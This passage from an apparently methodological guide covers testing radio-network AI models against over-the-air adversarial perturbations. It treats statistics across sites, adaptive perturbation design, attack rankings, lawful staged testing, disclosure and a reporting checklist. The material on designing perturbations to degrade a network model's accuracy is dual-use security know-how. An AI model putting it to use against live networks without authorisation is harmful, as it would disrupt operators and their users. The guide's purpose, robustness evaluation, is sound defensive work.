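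Recording more frames at the same places would barely narrow the interval, because the random error at a single place is only about 2 points with 1,000 frames per condition, while the spread between places is 12 points. Doubling the number of places to 24 would narrow the interval to about ±5.1 points if the spread stayed the same.

The same rule applies to other groups, such as receivers. If an evaluator wants to generalise to new receivers but has tested only three, and the effect has a standard deviation of 12 points across them, the interval is about ±30 points, even if the tests covered twelve places.

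The confidence interval is for the average effect across places like those tested, but an attacker need not choose an average place. If the effects are roughly normally distributed, the effect at one new place could be from about −9 to 45 points. At the upper end, the attack would be almost as harmful as in simulation. The evaluator should therefore report the result for each place tested as well as the average.

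### When the attack fails

If an attack does no more damage than noise, the model may be robust, the attack may be weak, or the test may be flawed. A few checks can help distinguish these explanations.

| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jam the receiver with noise stronger than the signal | Accuracy hardly changes | The attacker's signal isn't reaching the model |
| Receive the perturbation without the victim's signal | It barely resembles the transmitted version | The equipment or the channel distorts it |
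| Add the original perturbation to recorded clean frames | The attack works | The model is vulnerable, but delivery fails |
| Add the original perturbation to recorded clean frames | The attack fails | The perturbation suits only the simulated signals, or the software differs |
| Compute new perturbations for the recorded frames | Several strong methods fail | The model may be robust |

Computing new perturbations also helps to expose a weak attack algorithm. Saini and colleagues' attacks did more damage than noise only after they designed them around the 5G decoder. The evaluator should try more steps, different starting points, and perturbations from other models before concluding that the victim model is robust.

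A faulty test can also produce the result the evaluator expected. In Patel's factory recordings, the timing error left the software analysing mostly noise, yet the results at first supported one of the registered predictions. Once the error was corrected, they no longer did. Patel then used artificial data to confirm that the analysis failed without the correction and worked with it. The evaluator should run this kind of check after a success as well as after a failure.

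A test that finds no significant effect does not show that the model is robust. Suppose the attack had an average effect of 2 points, with the same 12-point spread over 12 places. The interval would run from −5.6 to 9.6 points, so the attack could still be making the network wrong on nearly a tenth more of its answers. If the operator cannot accept a loss of more than 5 points, the upper end has to be below 5. With this spread and an observed effect of 2 points, that would take about 64 places.

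### Adapting the attack before calling a model safe

The paired test keeps the perturbation fixed to find out how well the simulation predicts reality, but a real attacker could change a perturbation that doesn't work. Arp and colleagues recommend assuming an adaptive attacker, who studies the system for its particular weaknesses, and giving that attacker full access to the model where possible. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), researchers have spent a decade working out how to make tests against such attackers meaningful.

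For a radio attack, the evaluator can measure the channels, delays and frequency offsets at several places and design a new perturbation for them. The task is to choose the δ that maximises

(1/M) Σₘ L(f(rₘ + Tₘ(δ)), yₘ),

within the attacker's power limit. Here rₘ is a recorded frame, yₘ its correct label, f the model and L the loss. Tₘ applies one of M measured combinations of channel, delay and frequency offset to the perturbation. The result is a perturbation that does the most damage on average over the measured conditions. The evaluator has to test it at different places from those used to design it.

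Suppose that the new perturbation, sent by radio, reduces the example network's accuracy to 50%. The attack now lowers accuracy by 30 points instead of 18. This recovers 12 of the 30 points of effect that the original attack lost in the move from simulation, so those 12 were lost because the perturbation was designed for the wrong conditions. Radio propagation therefore protected the network less than the first test suggested. The evaluator should report both results, since the original perturbation tests how well the simulation predicts live results, while the adapted one tests how well the model withstands attack.

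An adapted attack can also show that a defence is weaker than it seemed. Gajjar and colleagues, for example, overcame the distillation that had protected an earlier xApp. The O-RAN ALLIANCE now requires adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked examples. Its 2026 update does not set a minimum accuracy under attack, so evaluators still have to choose one. A model that passes has withstood only the attacks tested, up to the power tested, in places similar to those measured.

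### Comparing rankings as well as sizes

Researchers often use simulation to choose which attack to transmit. This works if the best attack in simulation is also the best by radio, even if every effect shrinks. Suppose that the evaluator tests two more attacks on the example network:

| Attack | Simulated effect | Radio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original universal perturbation | 48 points | 18 points |
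| Perturbation designed for random phases | 35 points | 24 points |
| Single-step perturbation | 20 points | 6 points |

An evaluator who transmitted only the attack that performed best in simulation would have missed the one that did the most harm over the air. It is safer to transmit several attacks that work in different ways, including one that is only moderately effective in simulation but relies on fewer assumptions.

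To check whether the change in ranking is real, the evaluator compares the two attacks at each place. Some places are difficult for both attacks, and taking the difference between their results removes this shared variation. If the perturbation designed for random phases is better by 6 points on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 8 points across places, the 95% interval for the average difference is 0.9 to 11.1 points. The attacks' separate intervals could overlap even though this interval excludes zero.

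With only three attacks, finding the same order in simulation and on the live network is weak evidence that the simulation ranks attacks correctly, because a random order would match one time in six.

Sandler and colleagues found signs that the ranking of attacks can change even within simulation. At small sizes, perturbations designed for a whole modulation class did more damage than those designed for individual signals, but only perturbations designed for individual signals still worked after the researchers added strong noise. The two tests may have used different perturbation sizes, so noise may not be the only reason the ranking changed. Time limits can also change a ranking, as they did in Gajjar and colleagues' network test.

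### Safe and lawful stages

An evaluator cannot freely attack a working network. Transmitting in a mobile operator's band normally requires a licence, and many countries prohibit deliberate interference even in bands that ordinary users can use without a licence, such as those for Wi-Fi. Recording other people's communications may also be illegal. The evaluator has to check the national rules and get the operator's permission, then combine tests that each reproduce part of the live network.

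| Stage | What the evaluator does | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Cables | Connects the radios through attenuators or a channel emulator | Antennas, real surroundings and outside interference |
| Shielded room | Transmits inside a room that blocks radio waves | Ordinary echoes, long distances and outside interference |
| Licensed test network | Attacks the evaluator's own base stations and phones | Real customers, commercial load and any missing safeguards |
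| Passive recording | Adds the perturbation to recorded live signals or measurements | The attacker's transmission and all reactions to it |
| Shadow copy | Gives altered live inputs to a copy of the model that controls nothing | The attacker's transmission and the effects of wrong decisions |

Testing over a cable is the safest way to start and is good for finding faults in the equipment. But success over a cable is weak evidence that an attack will work over a real link. Smailes and colleagues' replay attack on satellite fingerprints worked much better through a cable than through an emulated channel.

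A shielded room adds antennas, but its echoes differ from those in an office or a street. Bare metal walls reflect almost everything, so they produce more echoes. Absorbent lining removes nearly all of them, which probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Echoes are more natural on a licensed outdoor test network, which can also include moving phones, though usually not many.

Running a shadow copy of the model is the closest most evaluators can get to live operation without affecting users. The original model continues to control the network while the copy receives the same measurements with the attack added. If the evaluator alters each record in a separate database as it arrives, the test can also measure how often the attack finishes in time. But the network never acts on the copy's output. If that output would wrongly switch off a busy cell, the cell stays on, and the next measurements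 don't reflect the shutdown. To see how the decision affects users, the evaluator would have to carry it out on the test network.

Data from one stage can also be used in another. The evaluator can measure the attacker's channel on the test network, calculate how that channel would change the perturbation, and add the result to the shadow copy's inputs. This only approximates a live attack, because the channel and the inputs come from different places.

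*Security Testing of AI* covers tests of a model by itself. It notes that the model's integration with the rest of the system also needs testing, but leaves that out of scope. The test network and the shadow copy each cover part of that testing.

The equipment industry also favours testing in stages. At a meeting summarised in the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *AI RAN for 6G* (2026), a speaker from Keysight recommended realistic emulation and digital twins before any live deployment. Viavi presented a method for detecting when a network's data has drifted from a model's training data. Both companies sell test equipment, but drift detection is also useful for attack tests. If an operator adds cells or changes the model's inputs, an old result may no longer apply, and the evaluator should repeat at least the shadow test.

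An evaluator who finds a weakness should tell the operator and the supplier before publishing it. The O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) has a public programme for reporting flaws in its specifications and in the O-RAN Software Community's prototype software.

### A reporting checklist

Ftaimi and Mazri (2021), in *Towards Evaluating Adversarial Attacks Robustness in Wireless Communication*, argue that attacks are hard to compare because researchers make different assumptions about the attacker. Many papers also leave out their weak points. Arp and colleagues found that only 22% of the problems they identified came with any discussion in the paper. A report on a paired test should include:

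- **Attacker:** goal, access, and knowledge of the model, signal, channel and timing.
- **Prediction:** the expected result, the pass mark and the date of writing.
- **Victim:** model version, training data, input processing and accuracy on clean signals in both settings.
- **Power:** SNR, PSR and PNR, with the place of measurement.
- **Controls:** accuracy under noise and shuffled perturbations in both settings.
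- **Delivery:** clocks, antennas, distances and any conditions added by calculation.
- **Result:** attack-specific effect in each setting, retained share and the ranking of all attacks tested.
- **Uncertainty:** number of places, days and devices, the result for each, and an interval based on these groups.
- **Adaptation:** how the evaluator redesigned the attack for the measured setting, and its effect.
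- **Service:** changes in throughput, lost packets or other harm to users, if measured.
- **Untested parts:** the stages completed and what each left out.
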